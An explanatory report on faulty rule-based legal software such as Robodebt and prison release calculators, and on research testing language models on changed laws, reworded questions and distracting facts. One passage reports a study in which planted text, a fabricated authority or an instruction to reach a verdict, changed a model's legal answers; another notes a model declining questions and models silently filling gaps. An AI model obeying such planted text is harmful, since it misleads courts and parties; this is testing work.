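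For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and then earn nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefit, but averaging makes it appear that she hid A$13,000.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$150 of earnings doesn't reduce it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. These are round figures, not the real rates. On earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, her benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of A$5,525, although she owes nothing. The table applies the same rules to two other people.

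| Earnings over the year | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 every fortnight, on benefit all year | A$3,250 | A$3,250 | none |
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing for 13 on benefit | A$7,150 | A$1,625 | A$5,525 too low |
| Nothing and A$300 in alternate fortnights, on benefit all year | A$13,325 | A$14,300 | A$975 too high |

Averaging is correct for the steady earner, so a tester who tried only people with regular wages would have found no fault. In the last row, averaging would hide a real overpayment if the person had not declared the A$300. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. He singles out students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. People with irregular work are also the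 most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

In January and February 2015, before the Robodebt scheme started, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal still went to cabinet, in a form that the royal commission found misleading. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging income without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, in which the government criticises its predecessor, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

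People who appealed often won. From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gave the first of five rulings explaining why the debts were unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal faulted the practice. The scheme still continued until 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful in late 2019.

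The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's explanation that the government avoided publicity because the Department of Human Services did not appeal Carney's decisions. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The department also "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept averaging other people's incomes. A ruling could cancel the debt of the person who appealed, but nobody with the power to change the software treated it as a reason to do so.

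### A divorce form and two prison systems

Some errors involve no difficult law. In English divorces, each party lists assets and debts on Form E. The version on the court service's website had a calculator that failed to deduct certain liabilities. Someone with £200,000 in assets and £60,000 in such debts would have seen net assets of £200,000 instead of £140,000.

*Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch*, in The Independent, reports that Nicola Matheson-Durrant, who worked at a family law clinic in Ascot, noticed that a client's figures looked wrong and told the Ministry of Justice. In New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015), a family lawyer said that practitioners tended not to use the ministry's version of the form and always checked the sums. The fault therefore mainly affected people without lawyers, who were the least likely to spot it. Many sub-postmasters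 in the Post Office Horizon cases also could not disprove a computer's figures.

The Ministry of Justice's *Family justice* reports that the ministry heard of the fault on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later, but did not immediately realise how many past cases the fault affected. Faulty versions had been online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014. Court staff checked all 36,527 cases with a form from those periods and found a wrong total in 3,638 (10%). Of these, 1,403 were still live, according to Family Law's *Errors in old Form E1 version*, so staff could alert the court before the cases ended. The other 2,235 had closed, and the court service wrote to the parties. A wrong total does not prove that a settlement was unfair, since a judge or the other side may have worked from the individual entries.

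On 2 July 2002, Washington State's Supreme Court ordered the Department of Corrections to give certain prisoners credit for good behaviour in county jail before they reached prison. The department changed its software code within days to comply. According to its *Good Time Compliance Computation Q&A* (2015), the new code applied the steps in the wrong order and gave some people more credit than the legal maximum, which was 33% of the base sentence.

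The order of steps in a calculation can change a prisoner's release date. In a simplified example, which is not the department's own calculation, a prisoner has a base sentence of 60 months plus 24 months for using a gun. Only the base sentence earns credit, at a rate of one third, so the prisoner should get 20 months off. If a program adds the 24 months before taking a third, it gives 28 months off, and the prisoner leaves eight months early.

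The Washington State Department of Corrections' *"Good Time" Compliance Timeline* records that in December 2012 a victim's family did their own calculation and warned the department that a man was about to be released too early. That month an assistant attorney general advised officials that they did not need to recalculate every sentence by hand, because a software update was coming. HeraldNet's *Internal review sheds light on role of AG in early release* (2016) reports that this advice contributed to a three-year delay. Austin Jenkins reports in *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates* that the governor's investigators put the total at nearly 3,000 early releases over 13 years, and says those releases resulted in two deaths, but the Washington State Senate's *Investigation of Department of Corrections Early-Release Scandal* (2016) refers to more than 3,200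 early releases.

The department fixed the code in 2016. About four years after the scandal, it found a different fault in how it calculated the sentences of people who had returned to prison for breaking the terms of their release. O'Sullivan and Brunner report in *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem* that at least a dozen people had left prison too early or stayed too long, and that the department might have to review 3,500 cases.

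A 2019 Arizona law let some prisoners in rehabilitation programmes earn three days of credit for every seven served, instead of one for every six. On a 1,000-day sentence, that reduces the time served from about 857 days to 700. StateScoop's *Software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars* relays a report by KJZZ, a Phoenix radio station, in which whistleblowers accused the prison system of not updating its software for the new formula despite several warnings from employees.

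The department admitted in 2021 that the program could not calculate release dates under the new law. Whistleblower Network News' *Hundreds of Arizona inmates imprisoned past their release dates according to whistleblowers* reports that the department denied holding anyone too long. Staff were calculating the dates by hand, but whistleblowers quoted in Gizmodo's *Software Bug Keeps Arizona Prisoners Behind Bars* alleged that hundreds of eligible people remained in prison.

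### The case for coding rules anyway

Rule-based software is fast and consistent. *Speeding into the Future* reports that cameras in Washington D.C. produced over 580,000 speeding tickets in 2013, while police officers produced about 80,000. Supporters also argue that the cameras reduce racial disparities in traffic stops, because no officer decides whom to pull over. A clerk may misread a rule only on some days, and reviewers may never find all the affected files, whereas a program makes the same mistake every time. This consistency made the Form E error widespread, but it also let staff work out which files to search.

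Outsiders can also read the software's logic if the agency publishes it. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language designed for the French tax code. Its code follows the law clause by clause, and programmers can prove mathematically that it has certain properties. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that a related program, Mlang, passed all 476 usable test cases that lawyers had written for the French tax administration for 2018. When some of Mlang's developers coded family benefits in Catala, a language meant for lawyers to read, their results matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from a separate coded version. These checks provide much stronger evidence than asking a judge to explain an intuition.

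Readers can still miss mistakes in readable code. *Catala* (2021) describes a test in which French lawyers took a two-hour course and then reviewed code containing a deliberate bug. Seven lawyers certified that the code did exactly what the law required, and only two of those seven spotted the bug. The paper calls this very encouraging given how little training the lawyers had, but it is less encouraging for a court deciding whether to rely on a lawyer's sign-off.

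### How to check a rule-based program

The easiest check is to run boundary cases, which are made-up cases at and on either side of each cutoff in the rule. For a benefit with a threshold of A$150, the tester enters A$149, A$150 and A$151, along with zero and a blank. For an amendment, the tester uses dates just before and just after it takes effect. Ten thresholds with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, far too many to work out by hand.

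Testers who don't know the right answers can still check whether the software's answers change as they should when the inputs change. For example, adding a debt to Form E should always lower the person's net assets by the amount of the debt. A computer can run this check thousands of times, and the faulty calculator would have failed it as soon as the debt was of the kind it omitted. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* mentions a project called TENFORTY that tests tax software on the same principle.

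Boundary cases cover only situations the tester thought of. Courts can supplement them by running past decisions through the program and investigating every difference, especially in unusual files such as those with several amendments or an appeal. The program being tested must not have produced those past decisions. In 2012, a test against Washington's release dates from the previous decade would have shown perfect agreement, because the faulty code had calculated them. Someone should work out at least a sample of the correct results by hand from the statute, as the victim's family did. The court should run the old tests again after each new version, because a repaired fault can return.

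Every legal change, whether from a statute or a court ruling like the one in Washington, also needs one named owner who decides by a fixed date whether it affects the code and confirms that any code change works. The owner should be able to suspend the automatic calculation and order manual ones until the repair is ready. In *Department of Corrections Responds to Investigative Report* (2016), the Washington State Department of Corrections acknowledges that external investigators blamed the delay there on "systemic failures of process and management", which a better programmer would not have solved. The owner should also keep old versions of the code, since a case from before an amendment may still need the old rule.

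Finally, there has to be a manual route for people whose circumstances don't fit the form. A clerk needs the power to override the result, record a reason and undo a wrong entry. One Arizona whistleblower described a disciplinary record that somebody had entered by mistake and nobody could remove, so the prisoner lost phone calls for 30 days. The manual route also needs enough staff, or people will wait too long. Clerks should report each override to the person responsible for the rule, who can check whether the same error affects other people. If ten families with unusual custody arrangements need the same correction to their child support, other families in that situation should get it without having to ask.

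## Testing a language model when the law has changed

When a statute changes, a programmer can correct a benefits calculator by editing the relevant line of code. A language model has no such line to edit, because its version of the law comes from training data that end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. These data often include several versions of the same statute, since old judgments and textbooks stay in circulation after an amendment.

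In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) distinguish two opposite errors. In post-cutoff staleness, a model applies a superseded rule because the amendment came after its training. In recency bias, it applies a newer rule to events that an older one governs.

One German test question concerns a tenant who receives notice on 10 February 2025 and emails an objection ten days later. The landlord replies that an objection needs a handwritten signature. That was true until 1 January 2025, when the law began allowing objections by email. A model trained on text from before the change will probably answer that the landlord is right.

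In another question, set on 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a motorist who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because German law has let police order such samples themselves in drink-driving cases only since 24 August 2017. A model that applies today's code would call the order lawful. Courts usually decide cases months or years later but generally apply the law in force when the events happened, so a tool with up-to-date law can still get a case wrong.

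*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether a model used the right version of a statute. It also checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. A benchmark built from past judgments can therefore mark a model wrong for giving the answer the court gave, or right for an answer that was wrong at the time. The 50.7% figure doesn't mean that half of new cases depend on old law, because some of the decisions date from the 1930s.

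### Answers from memory, web search and dated statutes

Prior and colleagues used a language model to write questions from successive versions of six German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then kept 312 of the 697 questions. Of these, 115 depend on an amendment made after the models' training cutoff, and 197 depend on an older version of the law. Of those 197, 84 require several sections of the law. A second language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of a legal expert who scored a sample of 192.

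The researchers compared the model's answers from memory, from web search, and from date-filtered retrieval, which searches a database of dated statutes and excludes any text not in force on the date in the question. To narrow down the remaining text, either the model chose sections from the statute's table of contents or software picked the sections closest in meaning to the question. The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome.

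| Questions and model | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered, by contents | Date-filtered, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amendment after cutoff** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
| **Older law, one section** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 81 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
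| **Older law, several sections** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 62 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 79 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. ChatGPT-5.1 scored only 40% from memory on the recent amendments. It may have been applying the old rules, since an amendment often reverses the answer. None of its answers got full marks for legal reasoning, and it never declined to answer.

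Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and the memory condition provided none. Even excluding the refusals, only about 30% of its outcomes were correct.

Web search helped the two Claude models a lot and ChatGPT hardly at all. On the questions about older law, web search worked better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, by 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring current text. They found no significant gap with the other methods and describe their evidence for a recency bias in the models themselves as mixed.

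Date-filtered retrieval gave the best outcomes for every model. When the researchers removed the date filter on a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially, though they give no figure. Even with the right text available, only about half of the answers on the recent amendments got full marks for reasoning, so a judge could adopt a correct result along with a bad explanation. The questions also stated the relevant date plainly, which made filtering easier than it would be with a real case file. The study has no results for later models.

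### Nine models and China's Civil Code

A much larger test uses real judgments from China, where the Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. The old statutes still govern many disputes about events before that date, such as a case decided in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the old statutes and half the new code. They call the collection TALD-Bench, for Temporal Applicable-Law Determination. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and lists the articles that apply. Its score for a case is

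(articles named in the right version) / (articles named by the model, the court or both).

Suppose the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law. A model that names one of them but replaces the other with its Civil Code counterpart scores 1/2. If it also adds an irrelevant article, its score falls to 1/3.

The table shows average scores for the nine main models, most at their highest reasoning setting. The last column shows the effect of adding a short hint to the instructions.

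| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with short hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
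| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

Without the hint, every model scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law ones. Huang and colleagues also classified the errors, weighting them so that a case needing three laws counted no more than a case needing one. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors came from applying the new code to a case under the old law. The reverse error accounted for at most 14%.

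An overall average can hide this, as it did for the 98% accurate tool described earlier. If 10% of a court's cases fell under the old law, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still average 0.77 (0.9 × 0.843 + 0.1 × 0.135).

The scores probably overstate the harm, however. The Civil Code kept much of the earlier statutes' content, so citing the wrong version will often lead to the same result, and Huang and colleagues did not measure results. The Thai study came closer to doing so. It gave 13 models either the text in force at the time or the current text and graded their answers out of 10 using the Thai bar's marking scheme. With the current text, models scored 0.45 points lower where the rule itself had changed and 0.79 points lower where the provision had been repealed, but no lower where only the wording had changed.

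### Identifying the old law and applying it

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models scored low on old-law questions because they had never learned the old statutes. They showed the models 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. One provision, from the old Succession Law, lets a dead child's descendants inherit in the child's place. The Civil Code extended the same right to the children of a dead brother or sister. The models answered between 88% and 100% of the 50 questions correctly. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law applies given the timing of events, such as when a contract predates the code but the dispute is about performance after the code took effect.

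These quizzes are limited evidence because each question offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Recognising an old provision is also easier than recalling it from the facts of a dispute.

The hints are more convincing. The short hint only directed the model to the timing of events and to retroactivity. It contained no legal rule or case details, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's old-law score rose from 0.135 to 0.474. Since the hint supplied no law, the model must already have had at least some of the relevant law available and not used it. So even if a tool correctly states the old law when asked, a court can't conclude that the tool will apply it.

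A longer hint, which summarised the rule against retroactivity and its main exceptions, raised Qwen3-80B's score to 0.512 but Claude Opus 4.6's only to 0.156. Most scores with either hint remained below 0.5. The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, so it is unclear whether the hints would also lead a model to apply old law to new events.

More reasoning effort rarely helped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 across all settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.131 and 0.146. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at its high setting. But the version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 0.292, higher than any of the nine main configurations, compared with 0.020 for the version that reasons first.

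A likely reason is that once a model has assumed the new code applies, its extra effort can go into choosing the best-fitting article of that code. Across models, old-law scores correlated only weakly with scores on general reasoning tests (0.15 to 0.19). With the short hint, the correlations rose to between 0.47 and 0.70, though they rest on only 10 to 13 model settings. In four models, the hints also made the choice of next word less certain wherever the reasoning mentioned a statute or its effective date. This is consistent with the models reconsidering which version applied, but does not prove it.

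Extra reasoning did help GPT-5 in a Korean test. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models a summary of a past judgment and a description of a later change in the law, then asked which timing of the act and the trial would produce the same result. Each question had four options. On questions where the old rule applied, GPT-5's score rose from 5% at its minimal reasoning setting to 49% at its high one. The description of the legal change probably worked as a hint. If so, extra reasoning helps mainly when the question already raises the issue of timing.

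TALD-Bench has other limits. Each run used 100 cases from each half, and the researchers averaged four runs, so the scores rest on at most 800 of the 51,956 judgments. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The benchmark takes the articles that courts cited as the correct answers, so a model that answered correctly would lose points if the judge had cited the wrong version or left out a relevant article. Two legally trained researchers checked about 1% of the judgments, but only to see whether the software had extracted the text correctly.

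Huang and colleagues also tested the later GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families without hints, and every configuration still did better on new-law cases than on old-law ones. GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting had the best old-law score, 0.410, compared with 0.682 on new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323 on old-law cases. These scores clearly improve on those of most earlier models, but a court still could not rely on any of these models to pick the right version of the law unaided. More effort again did not reliably help, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.406 at low effort to 0.329 at maximum.

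### When models fall back on superseded law

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that predict judgments change their predictions when a statute changes. It covered 31 types of statutory revision and found significant limitations in the five models tested. According to the summary in *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark for Taiwanese law, the models fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data.

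Both patterns could arise if models tend to reproduce the version of the law that was most prominent in their training data. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite Chinese statutory provisions as they stood in particular years. The recitations were most accurate for versions from 2021 and 2022, near the models' cutoffs, and got worse for earlier and later versions. For a court, the likely direction of the error therefore depends on when the law changed relative to the model's training.

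Case law also changes when a court overrules an earlier decision. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of overruling and overruled US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of the overruling decisions and asked which cases each decision had explicitly overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73% of the time, GPT-5 71% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B got less than 3% right.

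In this test the models had the right document, so better retrieval would not have prevented the errors. Some answers named only one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion merely mentioned. GPT-5 was right on 82% of the overruling decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, though the earlier period had just 17 cases.

The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly answered no in 55 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" in 131. Both models always rejected the reverse claim, that the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the dates alone rule that out. Because the correct answer to the original question was always yes, a tool that called every precedent overruled would have scored 100%. A court's own test should therefore include opinions that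 only criticise or distinguish a precedent. The study has no results for models later than GPT-5.

### How to test a tool on a change in the law

The first two steps below apply whenever someone asks a tool about an event with a specific date. The others are for testing the tool before a court relies on it.

1. Extract the dates of the events and decide which one matters. A contract file may contain the date of signature, several deliveries, a breach and a claim. In China, a dispute about a contract signed before 2021 can fall under the new code if it concerns performance after the code took effect. Huang and colleagues point out that a date filter alone cannot settle such questions. A lawyer should choose the date for each legal issue and state it in the request.

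2. Restrict the sources to the law in force on that date. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, every provision has a start date and an end date, and the software removes provisions that were not valid at the relevant time before it ranks the rest. In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, it returned the old rule that a recorded will could not override a notarised one, while tools without the filter applied the current code and reached the opposite result. The person using the tool should check that the filter is on, because search tools often leave the date out of their queries.

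3. Check that the database's record of amendments is complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested language models that review other answers for outdated sources. Given the old and new documents alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 citations to a replaced document. When a record with a missing entry wrongly listed the old document as in force, it caught only 1, and GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. The documents were internet standards, so the figures may not carry over to statutes, but a second model is clearly not a dependable check on an incomplete database. Someone should compare a sample of its entries with the official gazette.

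4. Test both sides of a known amendment, changing only the date. The tenant's email should be invalid on 20 December 2024 and valid on 20 February 2025. The police officer's order should be unlawful in March 2017 and lawful in September. The tool passes a pair only if it gets both answers right for the right reason. A tool that always applies current law will get half of the individual answers right but pass none of these pairs.

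5. Choose amendments from different periods. Some should be older than the model's knowledge cutoff and some more recent. If the vendor doesn't publish a reliable cutoff, as Prior and colleagues found with DeepSeek, the newest amendments available are the best substitute. A few pairs should involve changes in wording alone, where the answer ought to stay the same. These reveal a tool that has merely learned to change its answer whenever the date changes.

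6. Test the tool the way people will use it. If clerks won't type a reminder about retroactivity, the tester shouldn't either, unless the tool adds one automatically. Any automatic reminder needs testing on new-law cases as well as old ones. Twenty pairs are a reasonable start for one area of law, but even a perfect result on twenty is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The court should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the database, and add a new pair each time the legislature amends a rule that the tool's users rely on.

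## Testing a language model on unusual facts and reworded questions

Changing the date or any other fact in a question is one way to test whether a language model's answer depends on the facts that matter. The answer should stay the same if a party has a different job or tells the story in another order, but it should change if an unusual fact brings in an exception. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, call these should-not-change and should-change tests, and argue that a trustworthy legal tool has to pass both.

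### One case, edited both ways

Suppose a rule lets people return goods they bought online within 14 days of delivery, unless the seller made the goods to the buyer's measurements. Ms Khan orders curtains for £180. They arrive on 1 March and she asks for her money back on 10 March, so she should get a refund.

A tester first writes ten versions of Ms Khan's case with changes that don't affect her rights. In one, the curtains are green instead of blue, and in another, Ms Khan is a nurse. The tester then writes ten versions in which Ms Khan loses because she wrote on 20 March, bought the curtains in a shop, or had the seller cut them to fit her bay window. The table gives made-up results for three tools that all got the original case right.

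| Tool | Same answer after an irrelevant edit | Changed answer after a decisive edit |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "refund" | 10/10 = 100% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Answers at random | about 50% | about 50% |
| Applies the rule with some mistakes | 9/10 = 90% | 7/10 = 70% |

A tester who used only irrelevant edits would choose the first tool, even though it would answer "refund" with no input at all. Averaging the two rates doesn't solve the problem, because the first two tools both score 50%.

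As with the paired questions about an amendment, a changed answer should count only if both answers are right.

Two answers can also differ by chance. If a tool answers "refund" in 70% of runs on identical text, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Its should-not-change rate would then be about 58% even if none of the edits had any effect. The tester therefore needs to run the unedited case several times before attributing a changed answer to an edit.

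### The same question, twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured this chance variation using 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. The researchers used a language model to reduce each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked each model 20 times which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, and chose every other available setting to make the answers repeatable.

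A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users could not lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. Nobody outside the companies can say why, but one possible cause is tiny rounding differences between the servers that handle the requests.

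These percentages would probably be lower for ordinary legal questions, because the researchers chose cases that had divided the judges. The definition is also strict, since a model that gives its less common answer only 5% of the time still has a 64% chance of giving it at least once in 20 runs. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave the less common answer about that rarely.

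Stability also does not guarantee accuracy. Claude 3.5 was the most stable of the three main models, but it agreed with the court only 53% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 46% for Gemini 1.5. High agreement would have been surprising on questions like these. Still, a court could easily assume that a model is reliable because it gives the same answer each time.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument. In one case about commercial speech, the answers that upheld a restriction described it as no broader than necessary, while those that struck it down described it as too broad. A judge who reads one well-argued answer therefore can't tell that another run might have argued for the other side. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues more broadly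 that a persuasive opinion does not prove that principled legal reasoning produced it.

Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three main models, so most of the instability was specific to one model. The outcome of a close case could therefore depend partly on which supplier the court chose, much as some Catalan prisoners' risk levels depended on which of several equally accurate formulas the prison service used.

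### Nine ways to ask whether John is covered

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The parties disputed whether an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom reasoned that models trained on everything from novels to comment threads should be good at predicting how ordinary people use a word.

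Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. They gave each dispute to 15 models and worded the question in nine ways. In one version they asked, "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" In others they reversed the two options, or asked whether the model agreed that John was not covered. The correct answer may change from "yes" to "no" with the wording, but the conclusion about John's insurance should stay the same.

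In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, it wasn't. The researchers asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) whether it agreed that the person was covered, and separately whether it agreed that the person was not covered. Between the two wordings, the share of disputes in which the model found that the person was covered shifted by 44 percentage points, or 46 in the version trained to follow instructions. A party could exploit this by trying different wordings and showing the judge only the answer that most helped its case.

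Some of the nine forms also confuse people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome forms, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time.

Several models, which the researchers compare to stopped clocks, behaved much like the tool that always answers "refund". With the plainest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those six gave it in all 138.

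The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 came closest to these answers, matching the majority in 83% of disputes after the researchers had used the human answers to set its cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. In one dispute, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

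GPT-4, from 2023, was the newest commercial model in the study, and most of the others were small. It was much more consistent than most of them: at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of the 138 disputes. Current commercial products may well be more consistent still. The study is a strong reason for a court to try several wordings on whichever tool it has, but a poor guide to how much the wording will change that tool's answers.

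### Irrelevant facts and unsupported opinions

American bankruptcy law lets people keep certain property up to fixed dollar limits, and which state's limits apply depends on where they lived before filing. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) encoded these rules in software that writes practice cases and calculates the right answers. They added misleading material to some cases and tested 13 models, including GPT-5.

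Some additions were irrelevant facts. For example, a debtor who lives in Wisconsin spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which doesn't change her home state, or has her name on a savings account that belongs to her nephew. Others were opinions with no legal force, such as someone's view that an asset is exempt.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little or no accuracy when distracting statements were added to the first four of the five tasks, which include matching each asset to the exemptions that might protect it. Every reasoning model did substantially worse on the fifth task, finding the best way to divide the exemptions among all of a debtor's property, although the added statements were the same. A court that tests a tool with distracting statements only on easy questions could therefore approve it for work in which the same statements mislead it.

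The models also scored lower when a case combined several ordinary complications. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, with deductions for both omissions and wrong entries. GPT-5's score on the fifth task fell from 0.93 on basic cases to 0.74 on intermediate ones and 0.40 on advanced ones. Increasing the number of assets alone from two to eight lowered its score by only 0.034. Tests that change one feature at a time can miss this kind of failure, so some test cases should combine a complicated history, several assets and an irrelevant detail.

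When the researchers gave the six reasoning models correct answers to an earlier step, four of the models got worse at calculating how much property creditors could take.

### When a decisive fact changes

Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases. In many pairs, the cases differ in a fact that should change which legal provisions apply. For example, adding that a suspect surrendered should make Article 67 of the Criminal Law apply. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should, and 0.69 for listing exactly the right provisions afterwards. When asked to choose between easily confused offences, such as theft and fraud, it got the full set of provisions right 59% of the time and missed an applicable provision 39% of the time.

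Their results for edits that should not change the answer are harder to apply to everyday use. The researchers added text designed to mislead the model, such as a fabricated authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 listed the same provisions before and after in only 6% of pairs. This result is worrying if a party might plant such text in a filing, but it doesn't measure how the model reacts to an innocent detail such as Ms Khan's job. Some of the lists might also have changed if the researchers had just repeated the original question.

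The team proposes a remedy called LexGuard, which combines a language model with rule-based software. One copy of the model looks for facts that support the prosecution and another for facts that support the defence. A logic program then checks whether those facts meet each provision's formal conditions. LexGuard raised the score for getting provisions exactly right from 0.69 to 0.77, and the share of confusable offences it got fully right from 59% to 89%. Under the misleading text, however, its answers stayed the same in only 26% of pairs. A language model also helps write the formal conditions, so LexGuard needs the same checks as any other law written as code.

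### Claims written by people without lawyers

In nearly all of these tests, somebody has already sorted the facts into clear prose. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that this sorting is a large part of what a lawyer does, and that people without lawyers have to write their own questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and, in some versions, put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. In others, they added sentences about beautiful scenery around the question or scattered them through it.

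Accuracy generally fell in the three small OpenAI models Lou and Shin tested, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and decline to draw firm conclusions from it. Parts of the test were unrealistic, since few people misspell every other word and a tenant is unlikely to describe a mountain lake. The test was also too easy in one way, because real claims often include irrelevant details that seem important and omit facts that matter. Lou and Shin cite research in which models silently filled in missing information and answered 41% of the time.

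These errors mostly harm people who can't afford a lawyer. Roughly three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one self-represented party. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. A tenant might type three paragraphs about a broken boiler and forget to say when the eviction notice arrived. The landlord's lawyer would enter the date and probably notice if the answer ignored it. The same tool can therefore work well enough for the landlord but poorly for the tenant, who is also less able to spot the mistake. If the court uses such a tool to summarise filings, its mistakes could harm a tenant who never chose to use it.

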